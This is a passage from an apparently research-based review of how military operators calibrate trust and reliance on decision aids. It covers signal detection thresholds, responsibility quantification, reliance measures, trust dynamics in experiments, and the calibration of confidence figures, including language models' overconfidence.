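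Guo and colleagues divide such a shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the aid too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases. They compare people's results with a baseline and an ideal. The baseline is the result of whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. The ideal is the result of a decision-maker who chooses between their two answers as well as the available information allows. In the radar example, if the operator knows only whether a track is jammed, the baseline is 84.5% and the ideal is 89%.

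In a reanalysed experiment, people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. They beat the baseline but stayed well below the ideal. Almost all the loss came from poor discrimination between cases where they should and should not have followed the advice. They also followed it somewhat too often, but correcting that would have gained them very little, so a warning to trust the AI less would have missed the main problem. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their answers. Testing an aid with much weaker operators can therefore make human judgement seem worthless, even though the experiment left no room for it to improve the result.

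### How an alert should shift the operator's threshold

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence. It separates a person's sensitivity, written d′, from their criterion, the amount of evidence they require before acting. Two operators may be equally good at telling hostile aircraft from harmless ones, yet one may declare far more aircraft hostile because that operator requires less evidence.

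The best threshold depends on how common hostile aircraft are and on what each error costs:

β = (1 − P)/P × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

P is the probability that the aircraft is hostile before the operator weighs their own evidence. The operator should engage if that evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. An alert changes P, so the operator needs two thresholds, a lower one after an alert and a higher one when there is none. Douer and Meyer (2018) explain this for a weapon system in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

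Suppose one aircraft in ten is hostile, and the aid flags 90% of hostile aircraft and 10% of harmless ones. Of 1,000 aircraft, it flags 90 hostile and 90 harmless, so a flagged aircraft has a 50% chance of being hostile. The table gives the values of β.

| What the aid shows | Chance the aircraft is hostile | β if both errors cost the same | β if a miss costs nine times as much | β if a false alarm costs nine times as much |
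|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid in use | 10% | 9 | 1 | 81 |
| Alert | 50% | 1 | 1/9 | 9 |
| No alert | 1.2% | 81 | 9 | 729 |

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the operator should engage after an alert when their own evidence favours "hostile" even slightly. If a miss is nine times as harmful, the operator should engage after an alert unless their own evidence favours "harmless" by more than nine to one. If the aircraft might be an airliner and a false alarm is the worse error, the alert alone is not enough to justify engaging. The aid is equally accurate in all three situations, so the right acceptance rate cannot depend on its accuracy alone. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) accordingly defines over-reliance as a criterion that is too lenient for the stakes.

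The calculation assumes that the operator and the aid use different kinds of evidence, such as a camera image for the operator and radar for the aid. If both use the same radar track, the alert partly repeats what the operator has already seen, and counting it as fresh evidence would lower the threshold too far.

Rejecting advice that is usually right can make sense when one kind of mistake has worse consequences than another. In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) had people search simulated buildings with a robot that recommended light or heavy armour. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. Half of the buildings held gunmen, and the robot was right 70% of the time. When it recommended light armour, there was a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds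 on average. Heavy armour always took 7. A participant with no other information would therefore have saved time on average by rejecting every recommendation of light armour, even though 70% of them were right. The participants did not know how often the robot failed, so they could not have worked this out beforehand.

A recommendation can also shift a person's threshold without their intending it. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) ran an online experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. These participants required less evidence to say that the theme was present than people working alone, and adding explanations lowered the threshold further. Participants who knew more about the task were better at it but showed the same shift.

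Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the shift. In aircraft identification, a similar shift would lead operators to miss fewer hostile aircraft but declare more harmless ones hostile. People working alone were very cautious in this task, so a lower threshold could be an improvement where misses do more harm than false alarms, although Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias.

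### How much the operator contributes

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model, short for "responsibility quantification", measures how much of a decision comes from the operator and how much from the aid. For an aid that classifies aircraft and an operator who decides whether to engage, the operator's share is

share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

X is the operator's decision, Y is the aid's classification, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The denominator is how unpredictable the operator's decisions are, and the numerator is how unpredictable they remain to someone who knows the aid's recommendation. An operator who always follows the aid has a share of 0%, and one who ignores it has a share of 100%. Even occasional overrides raise the share substantially. If the aid recommends engaging half the time and the operator follows 90% of its recommendations, whether to engage or not, the share is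 47%.

Douer and Meyer calculated this share for a weapon system whose operator makes the best possible use of the aid's advice. The share drops below 20% when the aid's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's. A rational operator defers to a much better aid, so requiring a person to approve every launch doesn't ensure that the person affects many of them. The person may still take the blame when a launch goes wrong.

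The operator's share rises again if the aid's designers weighed the errors differently from the operator. With an aid three times as sensitive, the share grows from under 10% to between 40% and 50% when the designers' threshold and the operator's differ by more than a factor of ten. A good aid set to avoid misses above all else gives poor advice to an operator who mainly wants to avoid shooting down an airliner.

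The model gives the same share whether the system waits for consent or launches unless vetoed, because it does not account for time. That result does not apply to air defence, where an operator may have only 15 seconds to veto a launch. The model also averages over all decisions, so an operator who overrides such an aid once in 1,000 decisions has a share of about 1%, even if that one override saves an airliner.

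Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the predictions on 60 students. Each student played a factory inspector who judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while an aid showed a red or green light. The researchers made the task easy or hard by changing how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped. Every student used a weak aid, which classified 69% of items correctly, and a strong one, which classified 87% correctly.

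| Student's own sensitivity | Aid | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Low | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| High | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| High | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The large gap is in the second row, where students with low sensitivity should have left nearly the whole decision to the strong aid but kept almost half of it for themselves. Their combined sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, lower than the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and following the light. A large human share in a decision therefore doesn't prove that human control is useful.

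A second experiment, with 30 students of low sensitivity, repeated this condition and measured a share of 43%. The students also used an equally sensitive aid that was set to miss almost no defective items and therefore flagged 65% of the good ones. The model predicted that their share would rise to 73%, and it rose to 85%. They responded almost perfectly to this aid's red lights but gave too little weight to its green lights, which were right 99% of the time. The participants were mostly engineering students judging shapes for points, with no enemy or serious time limit, so the experiments are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size in a command post.

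### What each measure of calibration misses

Researchers use four main kinds of measure to judge whether people rely on an aid appropriately.

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | The operator's attitude to the aid | Whether the operator follows the aid, and whether the aid is right |
| Switching after advice | How often the aid changes a decision | Whether the change was for the better |
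| Sensitivity to right and wrong advice | Whether the operator follows right advice more often than wrong advice | How much each error costs |
| Response time | How quickly the operator decides | Why the operator was quick or slow |

Questionnaires only partly predict behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's stated reliance on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less reliance, so a high average score may come largely from people who check the aid least. A questionnaire given at the end also cannot show when trust changed, which is why some experimenters ask for ratings during the mission.

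Switching is a better measure of reliance because it counts only cases in which the person and the aid at first disagreed. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when they already agree, the final decision doesn't show whether the person relied on the aid. For quantities, researchers use the weight of advice, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how far a person moves towards the adviser's answer. If an operator would send 10 drones, the aid recommends 20 and the operator sends 15, the operator has moved halfway and the weight is 0.5. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was good.

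Both also require the person to decide once before seeing the advice and again afterwards. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used this procedure. An air-defence operator with 15 seconds cannot decide everything twice, so the procedure suits simulators better than live operations. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay participants, so experiments with military personnel, such as those at West Point, carry extra weight.

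The most informative measures record responses to right and wrong advice separately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose first answer was wrong switch to right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people whose first answer was right keep it when the advice is wrong. In Berger and colleagues' data, relative AI reliance was 34% and relative self-reliance was 80%.

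Combining the rates into a single number can mislead. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. Berger and colleagues' participants would score 34/20, or 1.7. Someone who followed 2% of right advice and 1% of wrong advice would score higher, at 2.0, while rejecting 98% of the right advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 to 3.8 percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice about equally often with explanations (37.7%) and without them (40.0%), so the higher score doesn't show that they got better at spotting errors.

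Measuring sensitivity also takes many trials. An aid that is right 95% of the time makes only five errors in 100 recommendations, too few to show reliably how well an operator catches them. If the operator catches all five, the formula for d′ gives an infinite value. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends a small correction to the counts and an estimate across several tests. Evaluators also have to know the right answer, but in a real engagement they may never learn whether a rejected recommendation would have worked.

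Response time is easy to record without interrupting the operator. Akash and colleagues used it as a sign of workload and agreement with the robot as a sign of trust, assuming that trust affects only agreement and workload affects only response time. In their fitted model, people in the high-trust state agreed with the robot 98% of the time, and people in the low-trust state disagreed more than 99% of the time. Trust in this model is therefore almost the same as agreement, so a participant who sensibly refused light armour would count as distrustful.

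A quick decision may come from careless acceptance, an easy case or long experience. Benk and Miller's participants took 28.9 seconds on average when they received a plain recommendation and 48.5 seconds when they had to explore the evidence without one, with no significant difference in accuracy. Decision times are more useful when evaluators also know which recommendations were wrong, because an operator who accepts wrong recommendations as quickly as right ones is probably not checking them.

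## How trust grows, falls and recovers

An operator using a new aid for the first time has not seen it succeed or fail, so their trust has to start from something else. Lee and See describe three bases for trust: performance (what the aid has achieved), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it to do). An operator might trust the interceptor aid because its splits worked in past exercises, because they understand how it calculates expected loss, or because the navy bought it for attacks of this kind.

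An aid's record, the way it works and its purpose can give operators conflicting reasons to trust or doubt it. A good record against aircraft is a poor guide to how the aid will perform against drones. An operator who knows that the aid treats every identification as correct has reason to doubt it in crowded waters, even if it has never failed in an exercise. Purpose is the weakest basis for trust, because an aid can perform badly at the job it was designed for.

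Trust seems to depend most on how well the machine performs. Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, cite a meta-analysis in which a robot's performance affected trust more than the user's characteristics or the setting did. Trust may not grow in a fixed order. A well-known 1996 experiment suggested that operators start with faith in a machine and only later judge whether it is dependable and predictable. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates and did not find that order. In their data, dependability, not faith, was the best predictor of trust.

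### Trust against self-confidence

*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control. Lee and his supervisor, Neville Moray, found that operators tend to use the automation when their trust in it exceeds their self-confidence, and to take manual control when the reverse is true.

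Trust alone predicted little about whether people would use an aid. Patton lists three correlations between trust and use from one of Lee and Moray's studies, which had 18 participants, and all three are slightly negative. Later work suggests why adding self-confidence improves the prediction. According to Patton, an experiment published in 2000 found that an aid's reliability affected people's trust in it but not their confidence in themselves. The two ratings therefore provide different information, one about the aid and the other about the operator.

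Patton tested the rule in three experiments. In the first, about 150 undergraduates dispatched trucks from a simulated warehouse while matching package codes. They could switch on a dispatch alert that was right in 13 of 15 cases. Participants who never switched it on had far more confidence in themselves than trust in the alert, and this gap was smallest among those who always switched it on. When the codes were harder, participants had less attention for the trucks, and their dispatch accuracy fell from 63% to 57%. But they did not switch the alert on significantly more often, and their self-confidence barely changed. They may not have noticed that they were doing worse.

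In the other two experiments, online participants steered a ship on a screen and had to identify which other ship was hunting or shadowing it. An aid highlighted the likely candidates. In the second experiment, with 50 people, the aid raised accuracy from 26% to 43%, but participants who did badly without it were no more likely than others to switch it on. The third, with 86 people, measured trust and self-confidence at each level of difficulty.

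| Other ships on the screen | Accuracy | Perceived difficulty (1 to 5) | Trust minus self-confidence | How often people chose the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.37 | −0.11 | 45% |
| 15 | 56% | 4.06 | 0.97 | 78% |
| 28 | 49% | 4.29 | 1.18 | 83% |

When the number of ships rose from 2 to 15, the task felt much harder, trust in the aid overtook self-confidence, and use of the aid rose sharply. All three changed little between 15 and 28 ships. Difficulty therefore seems to affect whether people use the aid, provided they notice it, but individual ratings of difficulty had almost no correlation with use. Trust minus self-confidence had a correlation of 0.32 with use, compared with 0.12 for trust alone, so Lee and Moray's rule predicts use better than trust alone but still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation.

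### When workload overrides distrust

Military operators often cannot switch an aid off, so they must decide whether to accept each recommendation as it arrives. Daly (2002), in *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment*, studied this with 40 US Air Force officers taking graduate courses and officer cadets. They directed aircraft against an attacking force in a simulator for airborne controllers, a job none of them had done before. The software recommended which aircraft to send where. Participants could accept one recommendation with a click, or all the current ones from a menu. Directing an aircraft manually took at least three clicks and some positioning with the mouse.

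Before the main scenario, Daly told half the participants that an enemy attack had taken the system down and its recommendations might now be unreliable. Half of each group also had to handle about two and a half times as many aircraft as the other half.

| Group (10 people each) | Trust afterwards (1 to 6) | Recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No warning, low workload | 4.72 | 82% |
| No warning, high workload | 4.90 | 84% |
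| Warning, low workload | 3.54 | 42% |
| Warning, high workload | 3.38 | 62% |

Both warned groups had similarly low trust in the aid, but the busier group accepted one and a half times as many recommendations. If an attacker really had corrupted the software, the busier operators would have followed more of its bad advice, even though they knew they shouldn't trust it.

The warning also had its effect without any staged errors, because Daly had no way to corrupt the software. Warned operators who had time to spare rejected most of the aid's recommendations, even though the aid was as good as before. Daly suggests that a side in a conflict could exploit this, since even a false belief that a system has been hacked would slow the enemy's decisions.

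### What a visible error does

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma looked at slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a nearby Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. Participants at first expected the aid to be nearly perfect. After they saw it make mistakes, they distrusted it, even when it was reliable.

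Some loss of trust after an error is reasonable. Suppose an operator thinks a new aid is equally likely to be right 90% or 70% of the time, and so expects it to be right 80% of the time. An error is three times as likely if the 70% figure is correct. After one error, the operator should therefore consider that figure 75% likely and expect an accuracy of 75%. If the first recommendation is right instead, the expected accuracy rises only to about 81%. Making up for one wrong recommendation would take five right ones, so trust ought to fall faster than it grows. Dzindolet and colleagues' participants lost more trust than this reasoning justifies, probably because they expected the aid to be perfect and so noticed its errors more.

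Wilson and colleagues cite research suggesting that people lose more trust in an aid when it makes a mistake on a target they find easy. Operators may assume that an aid which fails on an easy target cannot be trusted with a hard one, but different targets are often difficult for software and for people. Operators may trust an aid for longer if it fails only on targets they also get wrong, even though they cannot correct those errors.

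Distrust of one machine can spread to others working alongside it. *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration* (Shaw, 2022), a project for the US Air Force, describes an experiment in which 161 students supervised four simulated drones that labelled vehicles as friendly or enemy. Participants could check a photograph of each vehicle or accept the label. For some participants, one drone was right only 70% of the time while the other three were always right, so the best strategy was to check only the less accurate drone's labels. But participants who had no information about accuracy gave all four drones similar trust ratings and checked them about equally often.

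Another group learned each drone's accuracy in advance and received feedback after every answer. Their trust ratings did separate the poor drone from the good ones, so their trust was more specific in Lee and See's terms, but their reliance and performance improved only slightly. Because Shaw gave the accuracy figures and the feedback together, the experiment can't show which of them changed the ratings.

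### A test with serving drone operators

Evidence from people who do the job is rarer and less clear. Wilson and colleagues, at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, recruited 22 soldiers qualified to operate the Shadow or Gray Eagle drone. The soldiers searched a busy civilian area for a particular person during a 60-minute mission on the Army's simulator. They also tested an aid that reported the positions of enemy armoured vehicles. The aid's alerts were correct 90% of the time for 11 of the operators and 70% of the time for the other 11. All the errors were false alarms, and the operators had to check each alert with the drone's camera and confirm or deny it.

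Two standard trust questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups, but operators with the better aid agreed more strongly with two individual statements: that the system analysed problems consistently, and that they would believe it over themselves when uncertain. This is weak evidence of greater trust, because testing enough statements separately will produce some differences by chance.

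The result does not show that operators ignore reliability. The pandemic cut recruitment below the planned 34, and the researchers found an effect of less than a fifth of a standard deviation, where they had expected a full one. The task may also have mattered, because operators who must check every alert anyway lose little more than the time it takes to look at a false one, whereas the students at Cameron University could give up a correct answer by believing a bad aid.

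Fatigue may make operators more sensitive to an aid's failures. The soldiers usually started at about six in the evening, after a duty day of more than 12 hours. Among those who reported the most fatigue, the gap in trust between the better and the poorer aid was about 5 points, compared with 0.4 among the least tired. Wilson and colleagues cite a study of sleep-deprived people that also found this greater sensitivity. But the 22 operators were divided between two aids and three levels of fatigue, which left fewer than four people per group on average, so the finding is tentative but worth testing further.

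### False alarms and misses

An aid that watches for threats can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a threat, and operators adapt to each differently. Patton's review of earlier experiments found that frequent false alarms make people respond to alerts more slowly or not at all. Frequent misses make people less willing to assume all is well when there is no alert, so they check the raw data more often.

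In air defence, the first reaction could delay the response to a real missile. The second takes the operator's attention away from other work, a burden the aid was meant to remove. Two aids with the same error rate can therefore cause different problems. Wilson and colleagues cite a study of inspection systems in which trust differed between cautious and risky settings but not between error rates.

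False alarms are also easier to notice than misses. Operators discover a false alarm when they check the alert, as the drone operators did, but they may never discover a miss, because nothing prompts them to look. If trust depends on the errors people see, operators may trust an aid too much when it is set to give fewer alerts. A commander still needs to know how many threats such an aid failed to report, even if crews are happy with it.

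### Ratings taken during the mission

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, tried tracking trust throughout a mission with the Continuous Online Numerical Score. Participants rate their trust in the aid's recommendations from 1 to 5 whenever it changes, and a prompt appears 30 seconds after the last rating.

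The 28 participants, 11 of whom had served in the military, used four or eight simulated drones to find tornado survivors and bring them supplies. The aid suggested flight paths, switching between good and poor suggestions every three minutes. The poor ones could lead a drone out of the search area or through smoke. Participants did not know that the quality of the suggestions would change.

Participants checked 81% of the 841 sets of suggestions before deciding. When they didn't check, they rejected suggestions about four times as often as they accepted them, and they were more likely to accept without checking when their latest trust rating was high. Trust in the first three minutes averaged 2.98 with good suggestions and 2.66 with poor ones. This gap may be small partly because the suggestions went out of date. The aid planned each path from the drone's position at the time, so a participant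 who took time to check a good path before accepting it could send the drone back to where it had been.

When a mission began with poor suggestions, participants rejected more of the good ones that came later. Doubling the number of drones did not change participants' trust, and trust had no meaningful correlation with their performance. The trust rating also has a practical weakness, because participants often ignored the prompt until a researcher reminded them.

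Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, used the method in an F-16 simulator. Half of their 28 participants were pilots with a military background, averaging about 1,600 flight hours, and the other half had almost no flying experience. Each participant directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A mission contained five radar signals, each from a real target or a decoy, and the aid combined the aircraft's sensor data into a score for how likely each signal was to come from a real target. Participants learned after each decision whether it was correct.

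| Quality of the five recommendations, in order | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| All good, or three good and then two bad | 3.82 |
| All bad, or three bad and then two good | 2.37 |

Trust in the aid did not differ significantly between the missions where its accuracy turned bad and the mission where it was good throughout. Nor did trust differ significantly among the missions with bad starts. Scielzo and Lin conclude that trust depends mainly on the aid's accuracy early in a mission, and that later changes make little difference. If so, a pilot whose aid starts well may keep trusting it after the enemy begins to deceive its sensors.

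The design does not quite establish this, because the early recommendations in both mixed missions were also the majority. Participants who judged the aid by its overall record would have given similar ratings. The average also includes ratings from before the change, and for two of the four missions, the order of good and bad recommendations in the paper's text differs from the order in its table. A stronger test would compare missions with equal numbers of good and bad recommendations in opposite orders, using only the ratings given after the change.

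Eye movements could supplement trust ratings without interrupting operators. In three studies that Patton reviewed, people who trusted an aid more looked at it less (average correlation −0.31). This relationship is stronger than the one between trust and following the aid (average correlation 0.15), but too weak to be used to judge one operator's trust at a given moment.

### Repairing trust and noticing change

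After a failure, designers can try to restore trust with an apology, an explanation or more information about the system's state. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* summarises research suggesting that trust does not return in the same way or at the same pace as it first grew. Restoring it may require something different from what first built it.

Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling students why the aid might make mistakes raised their trust and reliance, even when this wasn't warranted. An explanation that only makes errors seem excusable raises reliance both where the aid is reliable and where it isn't. An explanation is more useful if it shows operators which recommendations to doubt. For example, an operator who knows that an aid mistakes tree shadows for soldiers can check its alerts in woodland and accept them in open ground.

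Losing trust in an aid does not always reduce reliance on it. The same review covers six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to errors by an AI adviser. In that experiment, reliance fell less than trust did, and people continued to follow the adviser too much. Daly's busy officers behaved similarly, whereas people at Cameron University distrusted reliable aids. None of the six studies formally measured whether reliance rose and fell with the adviser's accuracy over time.

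People's trust in an aid can fail to match gradual changes in its accuracy. In one experiment, people identified the dominant colour in a display over 300 trials with the help of an aid. When the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 50%, trust started high and then fell. But trust also fell in a group whose aid started at 50% reliability and improved to 100%.

Even an attentive operator needs many cases to detect a change. Suppose jamming cuts an aid's accuracy from 90% to 70%. The aid then has a 53% chance of making no more than one error in its next five recommendations, while an aid still working at 90% has a 41% chance of making at least one. Over 20 recommendations, the average is six errors at 70% accuracy and two at 90%, a difference that is much easier to notice. But a crew may not receive 20 recommendations in an engagement, and may not learn in time which were wrong. Somebody therefore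 has to tell the operators how the aid's accuracy has changed when jamming starts or an update changes the software.

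## Showing the operator how sure the machine is

An operator who judges an aid by its past record needs many cases to notice that its accuracy has changed. The aid could instead show a confidence level for each recommendation. In the example of clear and jammed radar tracks, knowing which recommendations to doubt raised the operator's accuracy from 84.5% to 89%. But when the recommendation is a plan, "80% confident" can mean several things.

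### What the figure can refer to

The opening example split three interceptors 2–1 between missiles worth 10 and 6. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the aid has correctly identified which missile carries the heavier warhead, and a separate 30% chance of jamming, which would cut each interceptor's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.4. All three interceptors are loaded and in range. The screen could show any of these figures.

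| What the figure estimates | Value |
|---|---|
| The chance that the inputs are right (warheads correctly identified, no jamming) | 56% |
| The chance that the crew can carry out the plan | 100% |
| The chance that the plan stops both missiles | 52% |
| The chance that no other split has a lower expected loss | 80% |

Jamming makes the plan less likely to stop both missiles, but 2–1 remains the best split. An operator would be wrong to reject the plan because the screen showed 52%, since no other split is more likely to stop both. The 52% is more useful to a captain deciding whether to turn the ship or call for help. Confusing the warheads makes 1–2 the better split but doesn't change the chance that 2–1 stops both missiles.

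When a plan has several steps, confidence could refer to the next step or to the whole plan. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), which concerns language models that carry out tasks in many steps, defines confidence at every step as the chance that the whole task will succeed. The paper uses this definition because a long task usually has many valid routes, so it is often unclear whether a single step is "correct".

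A percentage also doesn't show why the aid is uncertain. A 50% chance that an aircraft is hostile could mean that two good sensors disagree, or that no sensor has observed it well. In the second case, another observation may resolve the uncertainty. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that identification software should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to its users.

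### How simulation can produce the figure

An optimiser returns a plan and a score. Producing a confidence figure takes an extra step, often Monte Carlo simulation. The designer replaces each fixed input with a set of possible values and their probabilities. The software draws one value for each input, calculates how well the recommended plan would do, and solves the problem again to see whether another plan would have been better. It repeats this thousands of times and counts the results. In 10,000 runs of the example above, 2–1 would be the best split in about 8,000, and both missiles would be stopped in about 5,200.

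Testing a fixed plan is fast, but solving for the best plan again in every run can be slow. If the solver takes one second per run, 1,000 runs take almost 17 minutes on a single processor. That may be acceptable for a bomber mission planned the day before, but not for missile defence. Fewer runs make the figure less precise. With 100 runs, a true chance of 52% could be estimated as 42% or 62%.

The figure also depends on the probabilities the designer assumed. If the chance of jamming is really 60% instead of 30%, the plan has a 41% chance of stopping both missiles, rather than 52%. More runs would only estimate the 52% more precisely. A simulation also cannot allow for a third missile that nobody included in it.

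### Testing stated confidence against results

To test an aid's confidence, evaluators collect many recommendations, find out which were right, and group them by the confidence the aid displayed. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here m identifies a group, nₘ is the number of recommendations in it, accₘ is the share of them that were right, confₘ is their average stated confidence, and N is the total number of recommendations across all groups. Suppose an aid makes 100 recommendations with 90% confidence and 75 are right. The gap for that group is 15 points. If it makes another 100 with 60% confidence and 65 are right, the gap for that group is 5 points, and the ECE for all 200 is 10 points.

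The ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so it doesn't show that this aid is overconfident about the first group and underconfident about the second. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports overconfidence separately, as average confidence minus accuracy. For the 200 plans, overconfidence is 75 − 70 = 5 points.

An aid can have an ECE of zero and still not help the operator choose which recommendations to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens if the stated confidence always equals the overall accuracy. In the radar example, an aid that displayed 84.5% every time would have an ECE of zero. An aid that displayed 95% on clear tracks and 60% on jammed ones would also have an ECE of zero, but it would show the operator that the jammed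 tracks need more checking.

The Brier score distinguishes the two radar aids. It is the average of (c − z)², where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and the aids would score 0.131 and 0.105. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prefers this score partly because the ECE changes with the number of groups the evaluator chooses.

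Small tests are unreliable under either measure. A perfectly calibrated aid that labels ten plans as 90% sure has a 26% chance of getting eight or fewer right. Evaluators also have to choose what counts as right. DASH 3 assessed whether plans were viable, and a confidence figure that predicts viability may not predict success in combat. Verbal labels, such as "high confidence" and "low confidence" in the West Point study, need the same testing as percentages.

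### How well calibrated language models are

If asked, a language model will give a confidence figure without any simulation, but the figure is usually too high. Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on subjects including science, general knowledge, reading and logic. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

The gap was largest on hard questions. In one test, the models were given a person's sex and current age and guessed the age at which the person would die. They also estimated the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US life tables supplied the true probabilities. For the one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, it was 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. The models lowered their confidence as the question got harder, but not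 by enough. If planning aids behave the same way, they will be most overconfident on hard problems, where their plans most need checking.

Calibration varies widely between models. On the life-expectancy test, models that reason through a problem before answering had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them newer, on 200 multiple-choice questions, some of which only someone who had been in a particular place could answer. The two best models had a Brier score of 0.103, close to a human volunteer's 0.105. Five did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The worst was a recently released small model, so replacing the model inside an aid with a newer one could make the aid's confidence figures less reliable.

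Many wrong answers come with high confidence. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined models from six companies and found that, of the models' 167 wrong answers, 120 had a stated confidence above 80 out of 100 and only 15 had one below 50. An operator who checked only the low-confidence answers would have missed most of the errors.

A planning aid also has to estimate a plan's chance of success before anyone tries it. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models read descriptions of computer tasks and predicted whether they would complete them. Every model was overconfident, by 13 to 41 points, and the small models were less well calibrated than the large ones. This could matter for a vehicle or ship that loses communications and has to run a small model on board.

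The gap between stated confidence and actual success can be much wider when the model also chooses what to attempt. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on open problems in geometric analysis that the model had selected because it judged it had at least a 50% chance of resolving each one. Its average stated chance was 61.7%, but it resolved only 10.3% of them. It tended to give higher probabilities to the problems it resolved, so its estimates had some value for ranking problems.

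Selection probably explains part of that gap. A model that picks problems by its estimated chance of solving them will tend to pick those whose difficulty it has underestimated. Likewise, when an allocation aid compares thousands of plans and recommends the one with the highest estimated chance of success, that estimate is more likely than most to be too high. Evaluators should therefore test the confidence figures of the plans an aid recommends, since figures that are accurate across all the plans it considered may still be too high for the recommended ones.

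Developers may be able to get better confidence figures from inside the model. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy, but that their stated confidence hardly reflects it. Reading this internal signal and adjusting the stated figure to match it substantially reduced the calibration error. This requires access to the model's internals, which suppliers of commercial models often do not provide. These studies show that a developer needs to check an aid's confidence figures, but they do not show how large the error will be for military plans, because none of them tested those.

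### The icing experiment

The best-known evidence that a confidence display can help people comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle icing. Half the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, which was 70% according to Price (2012), in *Preventing Misuse and Disuse of Automated Systems*. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. According to Price, this display also showed the aid's confidence on recent trials.

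Pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy better. According to Price, the pilots who knew only the overall figure made twice as many errors on the main task. They were also more likely to follow bad advice, especially when they were busy.

An overall reliability of 70% gives a pilot no reason to treat one approach differently from the next, but the updated figure does. Part of the benefit came from pilots changing their minds after their first decision, so the result may apply better to drone routing, where a crew can still correct a poor choice, than to weapon assignment.

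The experiment does not establish how much attention the display took. The pilots also had to watch a panel for an equipment failure, which occurred once per session, and both groups missed every failure. McGuirl and Sarter took this as a sign that the display added no burden. Price objects that if nobody detects any failures, the test cannot show a difference between the groups.

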